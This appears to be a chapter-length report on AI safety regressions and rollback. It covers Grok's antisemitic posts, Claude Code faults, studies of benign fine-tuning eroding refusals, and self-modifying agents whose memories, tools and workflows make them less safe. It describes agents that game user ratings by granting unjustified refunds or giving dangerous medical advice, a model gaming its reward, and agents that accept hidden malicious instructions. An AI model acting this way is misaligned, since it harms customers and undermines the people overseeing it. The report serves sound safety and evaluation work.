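Outsiders also couldn't check the instructions that xAI blamed. The company had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change made the bot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history. xAI may still have used the line, because staff updated the public collection by hand and it may never have included the old code. The published prompts were therefore not a reliable record of the instructions Grok received.

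Other critics doubted that any prompt could have such an effect. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quoted, argued that small changes to a prompt don't push other companies' models into Nazism. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a more likely cause. Mowshowitz suspected fine-tuning too.

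All three were responding to the milder line about political incorrectness, before xAI named the other instructions. Telling a bot to match the tone of a hateful thread is a more plausible trigger. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, and imitating a thread doesn't explain those well.

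In reply to Bicking, Willison also argued that if one prompt change was enough to bring out this behaviour, xAI had taken a much looser approach to the model's safety than other companies. That holds even if xAI's account is entirely true. The harness probably set off the worst posts, but a better-trained model would probably have refused to write many of them. Rolling back to an older checkpoint would have helped only if that checkpoint was more resistant to the same instructions.

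xAI had also failed to control its prompts before. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, lists earlier incidents that the company blamed on unauthorised changes or rogue employees. In one case, an xAI staff member wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it. Because one person can edit a prompt in a minute, prompt edits need a release gate as much as new models do.

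### Anthropic's remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Continuous evaluation would probably have caught the routing error if the tests covered every group of servers.

It would have helped less with the faults of 2026, because a test that sends single questions to the servers never exercises Claude Code's handling of old reasoning. To find the deletion bug, a test would have to start a session, leave it idle for over an hour, and then continue it for several turns.

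Anthropic's second set of promises covers the harness. The company said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It would make sure that instructions meant for one model reach only that model, and have more of its staff use the exact public build. For any change that might make the agent less intelligent, it would add gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release.

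A soak period helps catch faults that take time to appear, such as a bug that occurs only after a session has been idle. It would have done little about the length limit, which had already been through weeks of internal testing, because the tests were too insensitive to detect the loss. The broader evaluation found it. Gradual rollouts limit harm and also make complaints easier to trace. If 5% of users have a change and half of the complaints come from them, engineers know to investigate that change. This works best when each change goes to a different, randomly chosen group.

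These measures take time, and Anthropic had reason to hurry because users were complaining about a program that seemed frozen. Anthropic's promises also concern intelligence more than safety. Grok's case suggests that tests of a new prompt should include hostile conversations and requests the model ought to refuse, even if the edit only changes tone or length.

Engineers could usually fix these faults quickly once they knew what to reverse, provided they had kept the old prompts, settings and server configurations as well as the old weights. If they didn't know, they could easily have restored the wrong thing. For example, Anthropic introduced the length limit on the day it released Opus 4.7, so users who then got worse code would naturally have blamed the new model. Going back to Opus 4.6 would not have fixed the problem, because the limit lowered that model's score too.

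## An experiment in repeated fine-tuning: tasks learned, refusals lost

In the Claude and Grok incidents, something around the model changed while its weights stayed the same. Retraining changes the weights, and keeping harmful material out of the training data isn't enough to protect a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it too. The harmless data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions and answers, according to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026).

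Later experiments showed that very little training can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had refused almost every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of such requests after training on just 100 harmless examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model that refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

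Both experiments trained each model only once, but companies update an agent repeatedly. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns several harmless tasks in a row.

### Three harmless tasks in six orders

The experiment used two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trained each one to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions. Each task had 5,000 training examples. A new LoRA adapter was trained for each task and merged into the model before the next task started, so the third version contained the original weights and all three adapters. The experiment repeated this for all six possible orders of the tasks.

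After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. A second model judged whether each answer complied with the request. The attack success rate is the share that did. Before any training, it was 5.8% for Llama and 52.1% for Mistral.

| Order of tasks | Llama, after first task | Llama, after second | Llama, after third | Mistral, after third |
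|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 76.2% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 57.9% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 73.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% | 67.1% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% | 62.5% |
| Mean | | | 33.5% | 68.7% |

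Every order left both models less safe than at the start. Safety also fell when the task stayed the same. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three batches and trained on them one after another, attack success rose by 22.9 percentage points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was less affected, but its mean attack success rate still rose from 2.1% to 8.5% across the six orders.

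### Approving updates one at a time

The science task shows why a company can't judge an update by testing it on the original model alone. When it was Llama's first task, attack success rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, or from 14 requests to 25, which a reviewer might accept. When it was the last task, attack success averaged 47.7% afterwards.

Knowing the current version's score doesn't help much either. In two of the orders, Llama scored 30.4% just before the science task, but it ended at 43.3% in one and 52.1% in the other. Part of that gap could be chance, since each order had only one main training run and repeat runs of the first order varied by a few points.

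Adding up the tasks' separate effects also fails to predict their combined effect. As first tasks, science, summaries and code raised Llama's rate by 4.6, 22.9 and 24.6 points. Together, these increases would bring the rate to 57.9%, higher than any of the six actual results. Only testing the combination reliably showed how safe it was, so approval should apply to the merged model, not the adapter.

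The choice of comparison version also matters. When Llama was fine-tuned on code last, after summaries and science, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 38.8% to 24.6% in that final step. A gate that compared each version only with the previous one would record a large safety improvement, even though the model still complied with four times as many harmful requests as the original.

Even so, if a company had rerun the 240 requests after each merge and rejected any update that caused a rise of more than five points, it would have stopped all 12 sequences by the second update. Smaller updates would be harder to catch, because each could stay under the limit.

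Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found another reason to worry about a series of small losses. They measured the direction in which a model's weights move when it trains on harmful answers. Then they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in that direction. As the weights moved from 0 to 6 on their scale, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. After that, the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

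This was a single training run, but a series of updates might behave similarly. The first few would pass their tests while using up most of the safety margin, and a later update that was no worse than the others would cause refusals to collapse. Rolling back only that last update would leave the model with little margin left.

Restarting from the base model, as Pioneer does, would avoid this build-up but would not prevent the loss of refusals within a single update. In four of the six task orders, a single task raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to about 30%. The old examples that Pioneer replays would preserve refusals only if some of them contained refusals.

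### Replaying refusals or matching the old model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two protections, separately and together. Both use a fixed set of 500 stored requests, which they mixed in with the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 are harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 are harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. Training then minimises

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r).$$

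The first term is the ordinary training loss for the task. $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $X$ is the set of task questions, and $Y$ is the set of right answers. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

The second term is replay, which trains the model to give the stored answers $Y_r$ to the stored requests $X_r$. The third is distillation, which trains the model to copy another model's outputs, in this case the original model's. $Z_r$ contains the scores the original model gave every possible next token in the stored answers, and MSE is the average squared difference between those scores and the new model's. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to 1 turns the corresponding protection on, and setting it to 0 turns it off.

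A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing too much, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model refuses. An example of such a request is a question about how to kill a computer process. The researchers used two public test sets, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard. The table gives averages over the three orders in which they tested every method.

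| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (original) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | With replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | With distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | None (original) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
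| Llama | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | With replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | With distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Replay made both models much safer than the originals on this test, but it also raised Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests from 13% to 66.4%. At the parcel shop, an agent like that might refuse to help a customer who reports a stolen parcel, because the message mentions theft.

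Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, so it is a good choice only if the company is happy with that behavior. The original Mistral model complied with nearly half of all harmful requests, and distillation preserved this flaw. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o had the same weakness, because it restored an earlier version that was also sycophantic.

Using both protections was a compromise. On Llama, the combination kept attack success almost as low as replay alone did and cut over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, the combination lost some safety, and the model still refused most of the harder harmless requests.

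The mix of stored examples also affects how often the model refuses. In two of the orders on Mistral, the researchers raised the harmless share of the stored requests from 30% to 50%. In one order, over-refusal on the harder set fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. A company could probably tune the mix further, but it would have to decide how many harmless requests it would accept refusing to prevent one harmful answer.

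Ordinary training without protection made Llama refuse far fewer harmless requests. Its refusal rate on the harder set of these requests fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. Most users would see that as an improvement, so an A/B test scored on user satisfaction could easily favour the version that had lost its refusals.

### Task scores did not show the difference

The code test scores did not show which models still refused harmful requests. Mistral scored 9.8 before training and averaged between 53.2 and 54.1 afterwards, whichever protection the researchers used. Llama went from 7.3 to between 52.8 and 53.9. Attack success among the Mistral versions ranged from 1.0% to 69.6%, so a release gate based on code scores would not have distinguished a model that refused almost all harmful requests from one that complied with most of them.

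The unprotected models' average scores on earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points from their peak, too little to raise suspicion. A model can therefore lose the refusals it learned before release while still performing well on tasks from earlier updates.

This is a serious problem for companies whose tests mostly measure usefulness, as the published evaluation suites for Cursor's Composer do. Refusals can be tested with relatively few requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 harmful requests for their main test and 750 harmless ones to measure over-refusal. A pre-release check needs both kinds, because a test with only harmful requests would favour the version that refuses most.

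### Looking for refusals inside the model

It would be convenient to measure safety from a model's internal state, without generating and judging hundreds of answers. Earlier research had suggested a way. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

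$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is the model's "refusal direction". In many open models, removing this direction from the activations nearly stops the model from refusing, so one might expect an update to be safe if it doesn't change the direction.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by comparing each final version's refusal direction with the original's. A similarity of 1 means the direction has not turned.

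| Training | Mistral, similarity | Mistral, attack success | Llama, similarity | Llama, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| With replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| With distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| With both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

The direction turned furthest in the versions trained with replay, which had the lowest attack success. On Mistral, it turned nearly as far in the unprotected version, which had the highest attack success. Similarity measures how much the direction has changed, and it can change because the model has learned to refuse more or to refuse less.

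On Llama, replay also seems to have changed how the model refuses. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model but only 6% after replay. The replay-trained model may rely on a different direction, or on a different layer from the one the researchers examined.

Cao and colleagues had more success with another internal measure. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer models. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to that model's fine-tuned versions.

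At the last word of the request, the probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful, even though they refused less often. The change appeared at the last token before the answer, where the activations for harmful requests had become more similar to those for harmless ones. This difference was smaller in versions that had lost more refusals (a rank correlation of −0.87).

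Guo and colleagues found that refusals were fairly easy to restore, as would be expected if the information is still there. A few safety examples brought refusals back. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without any training.

The probe is promising as an early warning, but Cao and colleagues tested it only after ordinary fine-tuning. Replay can change a model's internal state a lot while making it safer, so the probe might raise false alarms once a company adds protections. It also has to be applied to the right token, because at the end of the request it would have flagged none of the 138 versions. For now, it is better to base release decisions on counts of harmful answers.

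### Other ways to protect refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six existing methods for stopping models from forgetting old tasks. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then taught it one new task. After ordinary training on harmless maths problems, attacks on the model succeeded 66.0% of the time. With distillation on stored safety examples, they succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the model's maths score fell only from 24.8% to 22.0%. With a method that penalises changes to the most important weights, attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time.

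Distillation looks better here than it did on Mistral, probably because the model being copied had just had safety training on 10,000 examples. But when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the distilled model refused 14.4% of harmless requests, against 1.3% after ordinary training. With another form of distillation, which needs no stored safety examples, the model refused only 3.0% and was about as safe. When the harmful share rose to a fifth, however, the attack success rate for this second method jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, while the first method's rose only to 3.5%. A company that can't be sure its data is clean would do better to use the first method and accept the extra refusals.

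A company could instead leave out the training examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it would change the weights. They kept only the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median in size. Over a sequence of four tasks, this reduced average attack success from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Task scores stayed about the same or improved.

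The method needs no safety examples, but it increases the computing required by 51%. Training on less data explains some of the benefit, since keeping a random fifth of the data also reduced Llama's rate, to 31.9%. The figures are averages over all four stages, but a company needs to know the result for the worst stage, because users may get that version. Bach and colleagues did not include over-refusal among their main measures, so it is unclear how often ordinary users would have harmless requests refused.

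Guo and colleagues are more pessimistic about selecting data. They chose examples by how much each example's gradient conflicted with safety training, and found that low-conflict, high-conflict and random sets of 100 examples all did comparable damage. The two studies selected examples by different properties, so both results could be right.

Choosing data by subject is also unreliable. Cao and colleagues found that general instructions usually weakened refusals, while maths and medical questions usually didn't. But maths training raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points, and it did great damage in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. Even repeating the same training with a different random seed sometimes changed the result by more than 20 points, so a company has to test the specific model it trained.

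Another approach, projection, edits the update after training. SafeLoRA, a 2024 method, compares a chat model's weights with those of the same model before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It uses the difference as a guide to safe changes. If an update points too far away from that difference, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that fits. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this to Llama, attack success fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the harder set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting didn't help on Mistral, though a stricter one did for one task order. They didn't tune the method for each model or check whether it reduced task performance.

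### A guarantee for every future update

All these methods still require a new safety test after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose to do the hard work once, before any update. They look for a region $T$ of possible weights, containing the current ones, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

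Here $\phi$ measures failure on a chosen earlier task, such as the error rate. The variables $x$ and $y$ are that task's questions and correct answers, and $\delta$ is the highest average failure the company will accept. If an update moves the weights outside $T$, the software moves them back to a nearby point inside.

In the simplest version, $T$ is a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each weight. An algorithm calculates the worst result that any weights in the box could produce on a set of test cases. It then makes the box as large as possible while keeping that worst result within the limit, since a larger box leaves more room to learn.

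The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data, so it holds even for data that nobody has inspected. It also covers the hundredth update as well as the first, which puts a fixed limit on cumulative loss. But the guarantee has several conditions:

- **The current model must already meet the limit.** The method preserves good behaviour and can't create it.
- **The test cases must be a random sample of the requests the guarantee is meant to cover.** Attackers choose their requests, and may choose ones unlike anything in the sample.
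- **The sample must be large enough.** For a failure rate measured on $N$ cases, the company has to leave a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 240 cases and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 7.9 points. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, the worst result in the box would have to be 2.1% or less.
- **The box must leave room for learning.** A box that contains only the current weights is perfectly safe and prevents every update.

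The last condition is the hardest to meet for large models. The calculation overestimates the worst case, and the error grows with the number of layers, so the early layers may end up almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that recognises digits, and on the final layer of larger systems that classify images, hate speech or the tone of a review. It often matched ordinary methods on the new task while guaranteeing a useful minimum level of performance on the old one. They did not test it on a chat model's refusals, where the model chooses hundreds of tokens in succession to produce one answer.

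### Agents that see images

Many agents also read screenshots and photographs, and text-only tests may underestimate how much safety these agents have lost. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts text and images, on about 1,500 pictures of faces with racist questions and answers. This data was deliberately harmful, unlike the data in the other experiments. They then asked the model unrelated questions and kept the worst of three answers to each, as scored by a second model from 0 (harmless) to 100.

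The average score was 41 on text-only questions and 71 on questions about images. With a smaller LoRA adapter the gap was wider, at 1 for text and 39 for images, so a model that had clearly become worse would have passed a text-only test. The paper also reports 39 for a different experiment, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, but the gap between text and images appeared at every adapter size. If customers of the parcel shop can send photos of damaged goods, its safety tests should include photos too.

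Gulati and Raval also tried to repair the model. Training it further on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the image score from 71 to 41, and adjusting its activations while it ran lowered the score to 50. The original model scored about 1, so a company that has kept its old checkpoint would repair the model far more completely by restoring that checkpoint than by adding another update.

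### Small models and direct requests

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were already old by 2026, but the problem also occurs in newer and somewhat larger ones. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training and 13% to 22% after the updates that weakened it. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 3.1% to between 23% and 34%. Larger models may resist this weakening better, but two models from one family are little evidence. These experiments did not test the much larger models that the leading companies sell, or reinforcement learning on live use, as in Cursor's loop.

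Automated judges produced all of the attack-success and over-refusal figures in the sequential experiment, and no person checked a sample. Judging errors could shift the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 1% versus 70%. The requests were also direct. Someone who rewords a request or builds up to it over several messages might succeed more often against the versions that replay had protected.

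For agents, the larger gap is that none of the models used tools. An agent's safe behaviour often consists of an extra step, such as checking a customer's identity before giving out an address. Harmless training might remove that habit as easily as it removes refusals, but a test about cybercrime and chemical weapons wouldn't measure this. The parcel shop would have to run its own identity-check cases on every merged version.

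## Self-modifying agents: unsafe changes in memory and tools

In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the training data and decided when to update the model. Some agents now update themselves. After a task, they may save notes for next time, write a small reusable program, rearrange the steps they follow, or train on problems they have invented. Often nobody tests these updates before they take effect.

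*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. Three of its experiments used RedCode-Gen, a safety test made up of 160 requests for malicious software such as viruses and ransomware.

| What the agent changed | Model | Programming score | Harmful requests refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19.9% → 31.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | Not reported |
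| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46% → 60% | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The programming scores come from three different benchmarks. As in the fine-tuning experiments, each agent got better at its work while refusing fewer harmful requests.

### Lessons from ordinary programming

In the memory experiment, the weights did not change. The researchers gave a coding agent called SE-Agent 50 ordinary programming problems and let it work on them for three rounds, storing strategies that had helped. They then added these strategies to the model's prompt and sent the model the 160 harmful requests.

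Without the memory, the agent refused 159 requests and fulfilled one. With the memory, it refused 87 and fulfilled 33. The other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successes, a category that includes irrelevant and incomplete code. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on its past experience. This is plausible because ordinary programming problems give an agent many examples of finishing a task and hardly any of refusing one.

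The two prompts differed in more than the lessons, though. The original described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one added an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Some refusals may have disappeared because of that instruction or the extra text, regardless of the lessons' content. The set-up alone can change the refusal rate. Before any self-improvement, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of these requests in one of the study's experiments and 46.3% in another. A run with the same instruction and an irrelevant memory would help separate the causes. If any list of past successes makes an agent more compliant, screening the entries for harmful content won't help.

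The researchers also told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%, while the agent still solved 60% of the programming problems. Removing the memory and its instructions would restore the original refusals, but the agent would probably lose its programming gains. Restoring an old checkpoint would have no effect. Chen and colleagues warn that operators may retrain a model when they should isolate a memory instead.

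### Copying whatever earned good ratings

An agent's memory may also record how users rated its earlier replies. In one test, a customer asked only about the exchange policy. In the agent's memory, refunds had a success rate of 99.5% and policy explanations had 2%, so the agent refunded the customer's latest order. In another test, a user reported having been shot in the chest. The agent's memory contained complaints from users it had sent to hospital for minor problems and praise from users it had reassured. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested rest and deep breathing.

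Cursor's Composer learned to game its reward through training. These agents did something similar just by reading their past ratings.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand. They prepared 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave the agent three past successes and three past failures in each. In one run, an automated judge found GPT-5's answer unsafe in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 39. Human reviewers nearly always agreed with the judge. Without a memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer.

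A skewed memory can therefore override a model's judgement, but the test can't show how often a real agent would acquire one. Some of the invented figures are extreme, such as a 1% success rate for sending people to the emergency room. The prompts in the refund and gunshot cases also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agents were partly following instructions.

Another experiment let the memory build up by itself. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the service agent for 100 rounds, and another agent rated the replies. Safety on ten test questions stayed stable, then collapsed at round 60, after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. If real agents behave like this, regular checks could show no problem until shortly before the failure.

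This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from one simulation with ten test questions. In addition, the rater instructions printed in the paper are for a sales test, and they give a high score only for lying about a product. If the refund experiment used similar instructions, it rewarded bad behaviour from the start.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of them acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases once they had the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas. A company can therefore avoid much of this problem by testing models before choosing one, but it can't assume a newer model will be safer.

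A safety reminder in the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. The sales results are harder to attribute to memory, because ten of the models already acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of sales cases without memory.

### Tools that outlive their first task

A tool that an agent writes for one job can cause harm when the agent reuses it for another. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient. Another agent had written a tool that made two folders identical. When a user asked it to update one settings file, it chose that tool, which would have deleted the other files in the live settings folder.

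In the main test, agents did 25 harmless tasks, each followed by a similar task with a hidden danger. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The stored tool was faulty in about half of these failures. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, for example by skipping a security check. An agent without stored tools might make the same mistake, so the 65.5% figure probably overstates how much harm comes from reuse.

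Agents also add tools that other people have written. In one test, researchers hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of the six models refused 7.3% of the time. When prompted to assess safety first, it refused 69% of the time.

In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, newer models accepted the malicious code 82% to 95% of the time. A reminder cut this rate from 95% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi K2. It also did little about tools that the agents had written themselves, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had unsafe results in 40% of those cases. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent can use it. They did not test this, but it would not rely on the model to detect unsafe code.

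### A harmless-looking workflow

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for a better sequence of steps. The search began with a single step that generated an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three answers and selected one.

Nothing about this looks dangerous, but when someone requests malware, the selection step may choose the most complete program, which is also the most harmful. It can also discard refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always preferred code to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

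$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. Three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is only a rough explanation. But it shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals even if the model is no more willing to comply than before. Telling the selection step to avoid harmful answers lowered attack success only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

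### Training on invented problems

In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests also used in the fine-tuning experiments. The share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers examined one model's invented data and found nothing harmful, so harmless data can weaken refusals even when no person chose it.

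They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, the share of risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of the increase came from the agent becoming less cautious. For example, it refused to add a horrific picture to a video to frighten viewers before training, but did so afterwards.

Greater skill probably explains another part of the change. On a fake website, the original agent clicked on a text box and got stuck, which kept it from harm. The trained agent continued and clicked buttons that led to a malicious page. A company testing an early, clumsy version of an agent can easily mistake a failure like the original agent's for caution.

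The researchers tried further safety training on only one model, and it partly restored the model's safety. The share of safe answers had fallen from 64% to 59.5%, and the training raised it to 62.75%.

### Agents that store what they learn in many places

Self-modification doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, a free program for building agents, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite their own core instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in a file called SOUL. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against the weakest model fell from 53% to 33%.

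The agents may have learned caution because 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site discussed safety awareness. The test also covered only one rewritten file, so other agents may have changed for the worse.

Where the agents stored what they had learned matters more for rollback. They put it in their current context, new notes, log files, program code, the SOUL file and files describing skills. An operator who restored only the notes would leave the others unchanged.

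*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds task lists, permissions, login credentials and promises to users to the things that can affect an agent's later behaviour. The 435 works it surveys deal more with storing and retrieving such information than with controlling it, recovering it or giving it up.

### Restoring the parcel shop's agent

Suppose the parcel shop's agent saves lessons from its conversations. The shop releases a new version that grants refunds too readily. Within a week, the agent has paid 900 unjustified refunds totalling €27,000 and given a customer's address to a stranger. It has also stored lessons such as "refund upset customers at once". The shop then restores the old model.

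If the shop restores only the weights, the old model will read the new lessons and could easily keep paying. The shop also needs to attend to the other parts of the agent.

| Part of the agent | What may still be wrong | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It suits the new model but not the old one | Restore the prompt saved with the old model |
| Memory contents | The faulty version's lessons recommend refunds | Isolate or delete those lessons |
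| Memory format | The old model can't search entries in the new format | Convert the entries or rebuild the index |
| Tools | A new refund tool skips the tracking check | Remove the tool |
| Permissions | Staff raised the refund limit because ratings were good | Restore the old limit |
| Unfinished tasks | Forty refunds are waiting to go out | Hold them for review |

Memory is probably the hardest of these to restore. Going back to a snapshot (a saved copy of the agent's stored data) from before the update would remove the faulty lessons. It would also remove newer delivery addresses and a promise to call a customer on Thursday.

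*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) used text files to demonstrate the difficulty of undoing an agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the file removed the edit but also erased later work by someone else. A merging program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later work, provided that work was in a separate paragraph. When both edits had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

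The shop could make a similar selection if each memory recorded which version wrote it and which older memories it drew on. It could then delete the faulty version's lessons and keep the facts customers supplied. It should finish this before the restored agent uses the memory again. Otherwise the agent may base new lessons on the bad ones, and the new lessons would carry the good version's label. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well derived memories can be repaired, so the shop should keep testing after the agent starts learning again.

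Restoring a snapshot can also cause new harm. If the snapshot was taken just before a payment, the agent may pay again because its records show the payment as still to be made. In tests in *ACRFence* (2026), agents repeated a completed transaction in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A restore can likewise make an approval meant for a single payment usable again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the system needs to record which external actions have taken effect. The shop should keep that record outside the snapshot and check it before every payment.

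### Repairing what a snapshot cannot restore

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always roll back an agent's own information, but whether it can roll back changes to the outside world depends on the action. Restoring a snapshot won't recover the €27,000 now in customers' accounts. The shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as reversing a payment.

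*POLAR* (2026) traces this approach in agents to the Saga pattern, which two database researchers described in 1987. A program divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If the job fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents by keeping a log of their actions and working backwards through it. The language model doesn't have to work out the repair, which is sensible when a faulty model may have caused the problem.

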